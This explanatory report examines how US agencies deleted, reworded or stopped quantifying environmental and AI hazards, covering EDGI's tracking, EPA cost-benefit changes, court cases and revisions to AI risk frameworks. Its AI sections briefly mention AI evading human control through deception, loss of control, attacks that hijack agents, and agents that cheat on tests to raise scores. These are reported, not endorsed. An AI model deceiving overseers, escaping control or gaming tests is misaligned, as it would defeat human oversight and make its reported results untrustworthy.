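At the start of President Trump's second term, EDGI chose 4,429 federal pages to watch, 62 percent of them run by EPA. It picked pages that seemed likely to change, based on the first Trump administration's record, recommendations from partner groups and its own analysis of Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump term. EDGI or the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, saves a copy of each page every other weekday. EDGI's software compares the new copy with an older one and marks the differences. Team members discard corrected typos, routine news updates and changes to code that visitors cannot see. They record a change as important if it adds, removes or alters information, shifts the page's emphasis, or affects access to information, for example by removing links.

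The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative (EDGI) found 632 important changes to government web pages in the first 100 days of 2025, 70 percent more than the 371 it found in the same period of 2017, according to Michigan Public's *Far more environmental data is being deleted in Trump's second term* (2025). The count rose even though EDGI was monitoring less than a fifth as many pages as in 2017, when it monitored more than 25,000. Over the first six months of Trump's second term, it counted 879 important changes on 639 pages. The weekly average fell from 42 in the first 100 days to 22 afterward.

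The comparison probably understates how much the number of changes grew across all federal sites, because EDGI could not have noticed changes on pages it had stopped watching. EDGI chose the 2025 pages partly because it expected the administration to target them, so the almost tenfold rise in changes per monitored page does not show that the rate rose that much across all federal sites. The 70 percent figure also compares two Trump terms, so it does not show how much turnover is normal when a new party takes office.

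Another limitation is that EDGI's public list of changes, the *Federal Environmental Web Tracker*, contains only those its team "deems noteworthy". EDGI is also an advocate and opposed the repeal of the endangerment finding. It publishes its criteria, its code, and links to copies from before and after many of the changes, so readers can check individual entries. The totals are harder to interpret because replacing a phrase can count for as much as deleting a page.

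EDGI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists over 5,000 pages monitored and over 900 important changes during 2025. That total is surprisingly close to the 879 changes EDGI had counted by July, even though EPA removed at least 80 pages in December alone, so EDGI may have counted changes differently in the two totals.

Counts of lost data vary even more. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* (2026) traces the figure of 3,000 removed datasets, often repeated in news reports, to the counter on data.gov, the federal data catalog, which fell by about that much in the administration's first weeks. But the counter also rose by 6,000 in one month of early 2025 and fell by 2,000 the next, and such swings happen whenever agencies reorganize their files. Researchers who counted only datasets that agencies had stopped collecting found dozens. The Data Rescue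 Project, which copies public data, says that how many datasets were removed is "an impossible question to answer".

### Deleting, renaming, unlinking and rewriting

Agencies have made hazards less visible by deleting pages, substituting vaguer words, removing links and rewriting pages selectively.

The administration used deletion most heavily against environmental justice, the study of how pollution and other hazards disproportionately affect some communities, often poor or nonwhite ones. EPA deleted its whole environmental justice site on February 14, 2025. By mid-February, no federal agency had a public site on the subject, and the administration had removed all nine federal tools for mapping these inequities. EPA's December 2025 deletions included the site of its Climate Change Impacts and Risk Analysis project, which estimated the damage from warming, and pages on heat-related deaths,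 coastal flooding and children's health. In September 2026, EPA took down its climate research site, according to EDGI's *EPA’s Website on Climate Change Research Goes Dark* (2026). Deletion is at least easy to notice, because visitors get an error message.

Changing a few words on a page can hide its subject while leaving its advice intact. The Federal Emergency Management Agency renamed its "Climate Resilience" page "Future Conditions". On a page for water utilities, EPA replaced "climate change" with "near- and longer-term weather variability". The Department of Transportation changed "global climate change" to "future environmental conditions". An engineer could still use these pages to plan for heavier floods, but would not learn from them why past rainfall is becoming a less reliable guide to future floods. Someone searching for "climate change" might not find the pages.

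Removing links has a similar effect. After the December deletions, EPA's main climate page no longer linked to the few remaining pages on climate impacts. None of those pages appeared among the first results when EDGI searched EPA's site for "climate change indicators". The loss of the climate research site in 2026 also removed one way to reach tools and reports that were still online elsewhere.

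Selective rewriting is the most misleading of these methods because no error message alerts readers that something is missing. The sentences left on EPA's causes page may all be true, since the climate does vary naturally, but a student who finds only natural causes on a federal page called "Causes of Climate Change" will reasonably conclude that the government knows of no others. The administration's 2025 AI plan called for the same kind of edit, removing selected topics from the federal AI risk framework.

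In July 2025 the Department of Energy renamed its "Climate Change" page "Climate" and rewrote it to cover only the contrarian review commissioned by the Energy Secretary. EDGI's *Trump Administration Intensifies Suppression of Climate Information* points out that many of that summer's removals, including the removal of EPA's pages on adapting to climate change, happened during public comment on the proposal to repeal the endangerment finding. EDGI argued in its comment that the removals undermined the comment process and violated the Administrative Procedure Act.

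In the summer of 2026 the Department of Energy deleted more than 1,600 pages of advice on saving energy, at about the time it proposed to make appliance efficiency standards harder to adopt. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that agencies remove whatever could help opponents of a pending rule. Yoder reports in *Energy Department disappears website's energy-saving tips as costs soar* that the department left up its pages on the appliance standards, which would have been the most useful to people commenting on the proposal. The department did not answer questions about why it deleted the others.

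The evidence is better for a general intention to remove the subject of climate change. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, traces the strategy to a Project 2025 training video, which included a call to "eradicate climate change references from absolutely everywhere". But agencies carried it out unevenly. In the first six months, the only reference the Bureau of Land Management changed on its main climate page was one to environmental justice.

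Almost none of these edits would count as evidence-based delistings. An agency with new evidence about the causes of warming could have published it on the causes page.

### A mandate without a website

The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires the government to assess the effects of climate change on the United States at least every four years. The resulting National Climate Assessments describe the risks by region. The US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates federal climate research, published them on globalchange.gov, where readers could explore the findings interactively.

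In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the people writing the sixth National Climate Assessment, which the U.S. Global Change Research Program had planned to publish in 2028. The program also replaced a link to the fifth assessment at the top of its website with a notice that its operations were under review. The whole site went offline around July 1. NASA first said it would host the reports, then said it had no legal obligation to do so because the program had met its duty by giving them to Congress.

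NASA's legal argument had some merit. The Act requires the government to submit each assessment to the president and Congress, but it was passed in 1990, before the web was in public use, and does not mention a website. Static copies of the assessments also remained in a document repository run by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The government could therefore take down the site and still argue that it had complied.

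Stopping work on the next assessment is more serious, but a court may not be able to act on it yet. The fifth assessment came out in November 2023, so the four-year deadline for the next one falls in late 2027. Earlier administrations have missed the deadline. Environmental groups sued the George W. Bush administration over an overdue assessment, and in 2007 a federal judge ordered the government to produce one, which it did in 2008. Someone could bring a similar case after the next deadline, but by then the government would have lost years of work, and a judge who ordered a report could not choose its authors or write its conclusions.

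NOAA has a broader duty to provide the public with "reliable, useful, and readily available information on a continuing basis". In March 2025 its staff added a description of this obligation and the relevant laws to climate.gov, the agency's main climate site. Three months later NOAA began redirecting visitors from the site's homepage to another page and dismissed everyone who produced the site's content. The redirect message cites Executive Order 14303, President Trump's order on scientific standards, according to Techdirt's *NFP Restores All The Content From Climate.gov That Trump Attempted To Disappear* (2026). NOAA can say that it still publishes climate information elsewhere, and the statute does not specify how much it must publish.

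Both laws make it harder to claim that climate change is outside the government's responsibilities. They do much less to protect public access to specific findings, because neither specifies what must stay online or sets a penalty for removing it.

### What the courts have restored

The Paperwork Reduction Act, which mainly limits the forms that agencies can make people fill in, also requires agencies to give "adequate notice" when they start, substantially modify or end a significant information product. The Act does not specify how much notice is adequate or which products are significant.

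The leading case, *Doctors for America v. OPM*, began over health information rather than an environmental hazard. On January 29, 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets policy for the federal workforce, told agencies to take down public material promoting "gender ideology" within two days. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and FDA removed pages in bulk, including medical guidance on HIV and contraception. Doctors for America, a physicians' group, sued. One of its members had been using CDC guidance to manage a chlamydia outbreak at a Chicago high school.

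On February 11, Judge John Bates gave the agencies until midnight to restore the pages that the group had identified. In July he ruled for the challengers, holding that the government had provided neither the notice required by the Paperwork Reduction Act nor the reasoned explanation required by the Administrative Procedure Act. His orders covered only the removed pages that the challengers relied on.

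One of the pages restored by court order was CDC's Environmental Justice Index, a tool that maps pollution alongside poverty and illness. Pacenza and colleagues report that CDC added a banner stating that the administration "rejects gender ideology" and that the information on the page "does not reflect biological reality".

In the second case, the Department of Agriculture deleted climate pages, reports, data and tools in January 2025. The Northeast Organic Farming Association of New York and two environmental groups sued in February. The deleted material included guidance that farmers used to apply for federal conservation money, so the farmers could show a practical loss. In May the department agreed to restore the pages and began doing so. The parties settled in February 2026. The settlement helped the people who used those pages, but it sets no precedent for suits against other agencies.

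The Sierra Club and other groups have brought a further suit over the removal of EPA's mapping tool EJScreen and similar tools.

The doctors and farmers were in a strong position because they could identify finished pages they had been using, and saved copies showed exactly what the agencies had taken down. A judge can order an agency to restore such material and to give notice and reasons before removing it again. The agency may still be free to remove it after taking those steps, since a duty to give notice does not require the agency to keep the material published.

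Courts have much less control over what happens to a page after it is restored. A page on disease treatment or flood risk becomes less useful every year that nobody updates it, and an order to restore it does not bring back the staff who did that work. These rulings also do not stop an agency from adding a banner that disputes its own page. The Paperwork Reduction Act covers substantial modifications, so someone could sue over EPA's selective rewriting of its causes page, but EPA might satisfy the Act by announcing the edit. An announcement would still be an improvement, because readers would know that EPA had changed the page.

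The speed of restoration also matters. The doctors got a first court order within two weeks, but farmers waited more than three months, through much of the spring planting season, for the Department of Agriculture to start restoring its pages.

### Copies outside government

Volunteers and nonprofits have saved much of what agencies took down. In November 2024, before President Trump took office, the archiving group Webrecorder copied globalchange.gov, and EDGI helped found the Public Environmental Data Partners coalition. EDGI says that by the end of 2025 the coalition had archived more than 300 federal datasets and restored public access to five tools, including EJScreen. Former NOAA employees have relaunched climate.gov's collection outside the government, according to SEJ's *Former NOAA Employees Revive Climate Site Shut by Trump Administration* (2026).

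EPA plans to close its own web archive on December 31, 2026, taking offline tens of thousands of documents that go back at least 20 years. A co-founder of EDGI told Santarsiero (2026), in *The EPA is quietly killing its web archive*, that the information "will be lost forever". That is probably too pessimistic, because the Internet Archive has copied the site many times over the past ten years, as Jacobs (2026) points out in *EPA quietly “decommissioning” its web archive*. But those copies may be incomplete. The Internet Archive also has not yet added this collection to its full-text search, so a researcher who doesn't know a document's old address may be unable to find it.

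The Biden administration had announced the same closure in 2022, citing the cost, and postponed it after historians, librarians and environmental groups protested. Hostility to climate science therefore does not fully explain the closure, because an administration that accepts the evidence about a hazard can still decide to stop paying for old web pages.

Copies kept outside government work best for things that do not change, such as a finished report or a table of past measurements. They are less useful for anything that needs new data. Volunteers can keep a 2024 version of EJScreen running, but they cannot send out a national survey or require factories to report their emissions. The copies also depend on donations and unpaid work.

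A copy of a removed government website lacks the authority of the original. The White House's Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool identified disadvantaged communities so that agencies could direct federal money to them. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative (EDGI) and its partners rebuilt the tool, and anyone can use it to look up a neighborhood, but agencies don't have to consult the rebuilt version when they decide where to send money.

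## Hazards that stay on the books but are no longer counted

In January 2026, EPA issued new pollution limits for gas turbines, most of which generate electricity. In its economic analysis, EPA said that turbine exhaust helps form ozone and fine particles, and that studies have linked fine particles to asthma attacks, hospital admissions and premature death. EPA estimated the rule's costs and savings in dollars and its effect on emissions in tons. But it did not estimate how many deaths or illnesses the rule would prevent, or the dollar value of preventing them, although it had done so for its major air rules for decades.

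Fine particles, often called soot, are no more than 2.5 micrometers across and can reach the lower lungs. They are still a listed pollutant with a national limit. A hazard in this position keeps its legal status, but the calculations, staffing or deadlines that give that status effect no longer account for its harm. The loss is easy to miss and hard to challenge in court because nobody has to repeal a regulation or delete a web page.

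### How an avoided death becomes a sum of money

In 1981 President Reagan issued an executive order requiring agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations, according to Great Lakes Now. For an air pollution rule, the benefit side usually takes four steps:

1. Engineers estimate how many tons of pollution the rule would prevent.
2. An atmospheric model converts those tons into cleaner air in particular places.
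3. Analysts use epidemiological studies to estimate how many deaths and illnesses the cleaner air would prevent among the people living there.
4. Economists multiply each type of harm by a dollar value.

For deaths, the dollar value is the "value of a statistical life", which is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a rebuttal from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, gives an example. Suppose people will pay $10 on average to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Among 100,000 people, that reduction prevents one expected death, and together they would pay $1 million for it, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million. Economists estimate the real figures, which are several times higher, from surveys and from choices such as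 paying more for a safer car.

Most of the estimated benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades have come from preventing deaths caused by fine particles and ozone, according to Resources for the Future. By leaving out these avoided deaths, EPA removed the largest item from the benefit side of its cost-benefit analysis.

### EPA's case for stopping, and the reply

EPA (2026) said in the turbine analysis that its earlier methods gave the public "a false sense of precision". It objected particularly to a shortcut that replaces the last three steps with a national average benefit per ton of pollution avoided. A ton emitted upwind of a city harms more people than one emitted in empty country, so the average can be badly wrong for a particular rule. That criticism is fair, but it is a reason to run the full model when the decision is important enough.

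EPA also argued that the benefits become more uncertain as the air gets cleaner, because more of them come from reducing pollution already below the national limit. It is considering whether to treat those benefits separately. Resources for the Future replies that the limit is a policy choice and that expert reviews have repeatedly supported counting harm below it. Some studies find that each additional microgram does more harm at low concentrations than at high ones. Resources for the Future accepts that the evidence is thinner below about 8 micrograms per cubic meter. EPA had previously dealt with this by showing how much of the benefit came from each range of concentrations.

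A third complaint concerns rules aimed at other pollutants. EPA noted that reductions in fine particles and ozone had accounted for "most, if not all" of the monetized benefits of many such rules. There is a real legal question about how far an agency may rely on side benefits to justify a rule. But avoiding a heart attack benefits people whichever pollutant the rule targeted, and the complaint does not apply to rules aimed at fine particles themselves.

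EPA did not apply the same standard to costs, and this is the weakest part of its case. It lacked data on the cost of combustion controls for smaller turbines, so it substituted the cost of another technology and acknowledged that the result was probably too high. It also assumed that companies would build two to four turbines of a new, more efficient type every five years. It still published a net saving of $34 million to $87 million over eight years based on these assumptions. It could also have published a range for health benefits and stated its assumptions.

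An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" the effect on health. Officials can, in principle, weigh a harm without pricing it, but Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* reports that the turbine rule came with no analysis of health benefits. EPA described the illnesses in words, which gives officials little help in deciding how strict a limit should be.

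The final turbine rule would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by at most about 300 tons a year by 2032, so its health benefits were probably small. But without a dollar estimate of those benefits, readers cannot tell how much health protection EPA gave up in exchange for the savings when it chose this rule over the stricter version it proposed in 2024. The agency had valued that version's long-term health benefits at up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.

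EPA says it will resume putting a value on these benefits once its models meet "rigorous" standards, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). In its turbine analysis, EPA promises peer review of any new methods but sets no date. The Clean Air Task Force, the Environmental Defense Fund and two other groups have petitioned EPA to reconsider and strengthen the turbine rule. A lawsuit over the missing health estimates could be difficult. The law firm Bracewell (2026) reports that Jeff Holmstead, who led EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, told NPR that agencies must consider both costs and benefits but that courts have not decided exactly how.

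### The social cost of carbon

The administration had already told agencies to stop pricing climate damage. The social cost of carbon is the estimated dollar value of the harm from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. It depends heavily on whether to count harm outside the United States and how much weight to give harm to future generations, and climate science cannot settle either choice. The first Trump administration focused on domestic harm and used values of roughly $1 to $7 a ton, while EPA's central estimate in 2023 was $190.

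On the first day of his second term, President Trump disbanded the interagency group that maintained the government's estimates of the damage from greenhouse gas emissions. In May 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on that damage except where a statute requires it, and EPA left it out of the costs it counted when repealing the endangerment finding. Leaving the damage out has the same effect on the totals as valuing it at zero. An administration can give reasons for preferring an estimate of $7 a ton to one of $190, but even the lowest earlier estimate was above zero.

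### The 2024 soot standard with and without its benefits

In February 2024 EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter. EPA's *Final Rule to Strengthen the National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2024), a presentation on the decision, puts the health benefits in 2032 at $22 billion to $46 billion and the costs at $590 million. The table uses Power Magazine's less rounded cost of $594 million. All amounts are in 2017 dollars.

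| Effect in 2032 | With EPA's health values | With health valued at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Premature deaths avoided | Up to 4,500 | Up to 4,500 |
| Health benefits | $22 billion to $46 billion | $0 |
| Costs | $594 million | $594 million |
| Benefits per $1 of cost | $37 to $77 | $0 |
| Net result | Gain of $21.4 billion to $45.4 billion | Loss of $594 million |

The standard prevents the same number of deaths in both columns, but in the second it looks like a pure loss.

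In this example, even the lower estimate of benefits would have to be 37 times too high before the costs exceeded them. The two ends of the range come from different epidemiological studies, so the true figure could lie outside it, but EPA has not given enough explanation to support an error that large. The discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit is worth than an immediate one, matters far less. Raising it from the 3 percent EPA used to 7 percent lowers the benefits to between $20 billion and $42 billion, or $34 to $71 for each dollar of cost.

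EPA has a point about publicity. Its press release, EPA (2024), led with the top of the range, citing "up to $46 billion" in net benefits and as much as $77 for every dollar spent, whereas the presentation gave both ends of the range.

### Why the limit survived in court

Industry groups and 24 states challenged the 2024 standard. EPA defended the standard at first, but in November 2025, under a new Administrator, the agency asked the D.C. Circuit to strike it down. If the court had agreed, the old limit would have returned without a public comment period.

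In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA*, decided on June 26, 2026, the D.C. Circuit unanimously rejected both the challenges and EPA's request. EPA had argued, among other things, that it acted unreasonably in 2024 by ignoring costs. The court answered that the Clean Air Act bars EPA from considering costs when it sets these national limits, as the Supreme Court held in 2001. EPA must set them at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In 2024 it had chosen a level just below 9.3 micrograms, the lowest average exposure in the key US studies.

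The standard therefore did not depend on the dollar value of health, and EPA could not undermine it by dropping that value. Turbine limits are less protected because the Act requires EPA to consider cost in setting them. Omitting the value of benefits weakens protections most where officials have to compare benefits with costs.

The ruling may also help an administration that wants a weaker soot standard. The court rejected the challengers' argument that EPA must complete a "thorough review" of the science before revising a limit ahead of its regular five-year review. Brittany Pemberton, a lawyer at Bracewell, told Law360 that this affects what EPA can do now, because the agency had wanted to reconsider the standard. EPA would still have to go through notice and comment and justify a weaker limit on health grounds.

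On August 28, the US Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards* (Chemnick, 2026).

Much of the standard's effect depends on EPA designating the areas that fail to meet it, which it is required to do. States then have 18 months to submit cleanup plans for those areas, which normally have until the end of the sixth calendar year after designation to comply. If EPA made the designations in 2026, the deadline would be the end of 2032, and each year of delay would push it back another year. In 2020–2022, 119 counties had readings above the new limit.

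EPA's motion, quoted in Mitchell Williams' *Clean Air Act US Court of Appeals Addresses EPA Motion for Vacatur*, gave February 7, 2026 as the deadline for designations. EPA had asked the court to strike down the standard before that date. In July, Harvard EELP's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* still described the designations as something the ruling would pressure EPA to make. The standard has some force without them because large new plants already need permits that take it into account.

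### Fewer scientists and later deadlines

An agency also needs people who can keep the scientific basis for a limit current. In July 2025 EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which had about 1,500 staff. The office's scientists wrote the Integrated Science Assessments, the evidence reviews on which EPA bases its national air quality limits. EPA moved some of the office's work to a new office under the Administrator and said the change would bring science closer to rulemaking.

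That could help, because research is of little use to decision-makers if it arrives after they have decided. But the Clean Air Act still requires a thorough review of each limit every five years, and EPA often finished these reviews late even when the old office was fully staffed. With fewer specialists, EPA could fall further behind or produce thinner reviews that are easier to challenge. Studies published since the last review would then have no effect on the limit, even if they showed that the pollutant was more dangerous than EPA had thought.

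Postponing a deadline takes even less effort than closing an office. In March 2024 the EPA issued a rule requiring oil and gas companies to leak and vent less methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. In July 2025 it kept the requirements in the regulations but postponed several of the deadlines, some to January 2027, through an interim rule that took effect before the public could comment.

Companies said they could not get equipment and complete tests in time to meet EPA's methane deadlines, and a deadline does not protect people if companies cannot meet it. But an agency can use a postponement to keep a rule from taking effect while it prepares to weaken it. In October 2026, D.C. Circuit judges seemed unsure that EPA had acted properly in extending the deadlines, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal*. The European Union has likewise postponed duties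 for high-risk systems in its AI Act.

### Signs that a government has stopped counting a harm

In any field where a government publishes its analyses, budgets and deadlines, outsiders can look for signs that it has stopped counting a hazard it still officially recognizes. Each sign can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Costs have dollar values, but harms appear only in words or physical units | The cost and benefit tables, compared with those for earlier rules | The harm is too small to be worth estimating |
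| Officials reject uncertain estimates of harm but accept uncertain estimates of cost | The sections on assumptions and data gaps | The costs really are easier to measure |
| An agency suspends a measurement without saying what would restart it | The announcement, and any plan for peer review | The agency needs time to develop a better method |
| A step that should follow recognition is overdue | The statute's timetable | The agency is usually late |
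| Deadlines move while the duties stay the same | Successive versions of the rule | Companies cannot get the necessary equipment |
| The specialists leave and their regular reports stop | Budgets, staff lists and publication dates | Another office has taken over the work |

Several of these signs together are stronger evidence than one, especially if every change makes the hazard look smaller or delays action on it. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the missing figure themselves. EPA still publishes emissions in tons, so an economist can multiply them by the last per-ton values the agency used. This estimate will have the weaknesses of the shortcut that EPA criticized, but it will show whether the omitted harm is large enough to change the decision.

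## Where AI risk categories are listed, and which have been dropped

The US government has mostly recognized AI hazards through weaker instruments than a Clean Air Act finding or a national soot limit. The best-known federal list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate companies. OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, describes the NIST framework as non-binding and voluntary.

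| Where hazards appear | What it covers | Place in the ranking of instruments | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 US executive order on AI (revoked) | Weapons, cyberattacks, escape from human control, and other harms such as discrimination | Executive order | Any president |
| The NIST framework and its companion on generative AI | Traits of trustworthy AI, and 12 risks of generative AI | Voluntary framework | NIST, or officials above it |
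| US and UK government AI institutes | No binding list, only priorities for testing and research | Below guidance, since an announcement is enough | The responsible secretary or minister |
| The EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Voluntary, but tied to duties in a statute | The European Commission, working with outside drafters |
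| Developers' safety frameworks | Varies by company, usually including biological weapons and cyberattacks | Outside the ranking, because no public body issues them | The company |

Some newer state laws, such as California's SB 53, also name AI hazards, and sector regulators have begun to list them in guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework that pairs each part of a bank's controls with an AI-specific risk. OCC (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", for reasons explained below.

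### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's October 2023 order defined the most powerful AI models partly by the dangers they could pose. It gave three examples: helping nonexperts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Companies training very large models had to tell the government about their safety tests.

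President Trump revoked the order without a comment period on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed a replacement that called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and told officials to undo agency actions under the old order that conflicted with the new policy. The White House also called the old requirements burdensome. Neither objection concerns whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so the revocation was a reversal in the sense used here.

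In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reporting duty a regular requirement. The regulation would have outlasted the order, but the department ran out of time to finalize it.

Much of what Biden's order recognized survived elsewhere. NIST had already written a guide to generative AI, the kind that creates text, images and other content, "pursuant to" the order. That guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, covers 12 risks, including weapons and cyberattacks. NIST's framework page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still offered the profile in June 2026, 17 months after the order ended.

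The new administration soon recognized two of the order's three dangers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it directed NIST to lead evaluations of advanced models for weapons and cyber risks, according to a summary by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. The administration only partly recognized the third danger, escape from human control. The plan proposed research on controlling AI systems, because unpredictable ones are hard to use in national security work, but CSET's summary of the evaluations does not mention this danger. The plan did not restore the duty to report.

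### What NIST has to delete

Under the same plan, NIST was to remove all mention of misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Three officials wrote the plan: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, acting as national security adviser. EDUCAUSE Review's *Trump AI Action Plan* connects the instruction to a government-wide effort to end work on these subjects, including by removing climate information from agency websites.

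The instruction doesn't closely match the text of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). CSET noted that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. The framework's description of AI harms refers to the environment and the planet rather than to climate change. Of the topics the instruction names, only diversity, equity and inclusion are mentioned explicitly, mostly in discussing who should manage AI risks.

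The table shows which passages NIST might have to change. The wording of the main framework comes from AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, a copy in an archive of AI laws and policies.

| Passage | Subject | Does the instruction cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritize "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" | Who manages the risks | Yes |
| Choose teams that "reflect demographic diversity" | Who manages the risks | Probably |
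| Evaluate "fairness and bias" | A hazard | Only on a broad reading of "equity" |
| Assess the environmental impact of training models | A hazard | Only on a broad reading of "climate change" |
| Generative AI Profile: large-scale disinformation and misinformation | A hazard | Only if "framework" includes its companion |
| Generative AI Profile: environmental impacts of heavy computing | A hazard | Only if both terms have a broad meaning |

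On a literal reading, NIST could obey without removing any hazards from the main framework. The framework would lose advice about staffing, which is not an AI risk category. On a broad reading, NIST could remove three hazards: false information, environmental damage and unfair bias.

A broad reading of the Action Plan's instruction would be hard to defend as evidence-based delisting. NIST restricted the Generative AI Profile to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base". For example, it cited an estimate that training one language model can emit as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights between San Francisco and New York (quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, 2024). The Action Plan could have disputed that estimate or argued that the emissions are small compared with those of other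 industries, but it did neither and placed the instruction in a section on free speech and American values.

### A revision still in progress

As of the latest notices on its websites, NIST had not released a revised framework after sixteen months, which is ample time to delete a few phrases. In March 2026, slides for NIST's outside advisory committee listed the "Revised NIST AI RMF" as upcoming work (NIST (2026)). In June, the framework page still described version 1.0 as under revision. In August, a notice on NIST's AI resource site gave the same status and repeated the three subjects that the White House wanted removed.

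NIST has not explained the delay. The slides group the new framework with resources meant to "advance Administration priorities in high-priority domains", which suggests a larger rewrite than the plan's one sentence requires. Companies can still download the original, and NIST is still building on it. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a companion to it on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

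NIST developed the first version of its framework in public over 18 months, with contributions from more than 240 organizations, according to *AI Risk Management Framework*, a page on its resource site. It held three workshops and took comments on two drafts. Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law, but the consultation was largely NIST's own choice and does not bind it when it revises the text. In the framework, NIST promised to log every change in a version table and said it expected a formal review with outside input by 2028. If it keeps the log, readers will at least be able to see what was removed, unlike visitors to EPA's edited page on the causes of climate change.

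In January 2025 the framework page linked to a State Department guide on managing AI's risks to human rights (NIST 2025), but by June 2026 the link was gone.

### Renaming AI

President Trump ordered a more sweeping edit on September 29, 2026, telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents. NIST retitled its main AI topic page the next afternoon. The page, now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

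The order deleted no hazard, but it shows how far a president can control wording. *AI by any other name* (Dickey) explains that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, does not require anyone to rewrite old regulations or contracts, and asks the president's science adviser to propose any changes that Congress would have to make. Compliance has been uneven. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, even though Trump had called people who avoid the new term "the enemy".

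### From safety institutes to security institutes

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes after the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. By funding the institutes' tests for hazards, the two governments recognized those hazards in practice as concerns.

On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the British government was renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. At its founding, the institute's priorities had included AI's effects on society as well as dangerous capabilities and loss of control. The government said the institute would now concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government made the change without a consultation, which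 it was not required to hold.

The narrowing was less drastic in practice than the announcement suggested. The institute's later research agenda still included human influence and the resilience of society. Its researchers also helped run experiments with almost 77,000 participants on political persuasion by chatbots, in which methods that made the chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The institute thus continued to produce evidence about AI and false information, but it cut back more on bias.

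In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from its agreement with members of the US AI Safety Institute's research consortium, and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias" instead. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and directed the center toward demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

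By March 2026 CAISI's stated aims were to promote the adoption of American AI, shape international conditions in its favor, track competition with China, and keep American AI secure. Its national security evaluations covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. It led a task force of agencies including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy. Its agreements with leading developers let it test models before and after release.

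CAISI has also studied problems that would have fitted under its old name. It built a system that searches for attacks that could hijack AI agents, and it published research on agents that cheat on tests to get higher scores, which is a safety problem even when no attacker is involved.

### What NIST has added

Some hazards have gained recognition under the present administration. In November 2026 NIST published a report on AI incidents, based on a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about the report, says the report covers harm from misuse, malfunction and "unintended actions" as well as attacks on AI systems. A week later NIST released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and invited comments until December 18 (NIST, 2026).

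Both additions are in guidance, so a later administration could withdraw them as easily as this one could withdraw the old entries on misinformation. NIST did use a more open process for the additions, consulting people before it published the incident report and now taking comments on the draft. In contrast, the White House decided which subjects to remove from the framework before NIST began revising it.

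### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act's code of practice gives them a voluntary way to show compliance. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office led the drafting, with nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society.

The first draft, published in November 2024, named six kinds of systemic risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The third draft, published in March 2025, moved discrimination to a second list of risks that companies did not have to consider. Civil society groups protested, as did members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act and thought the draft made protecting fundamental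 rights optional.

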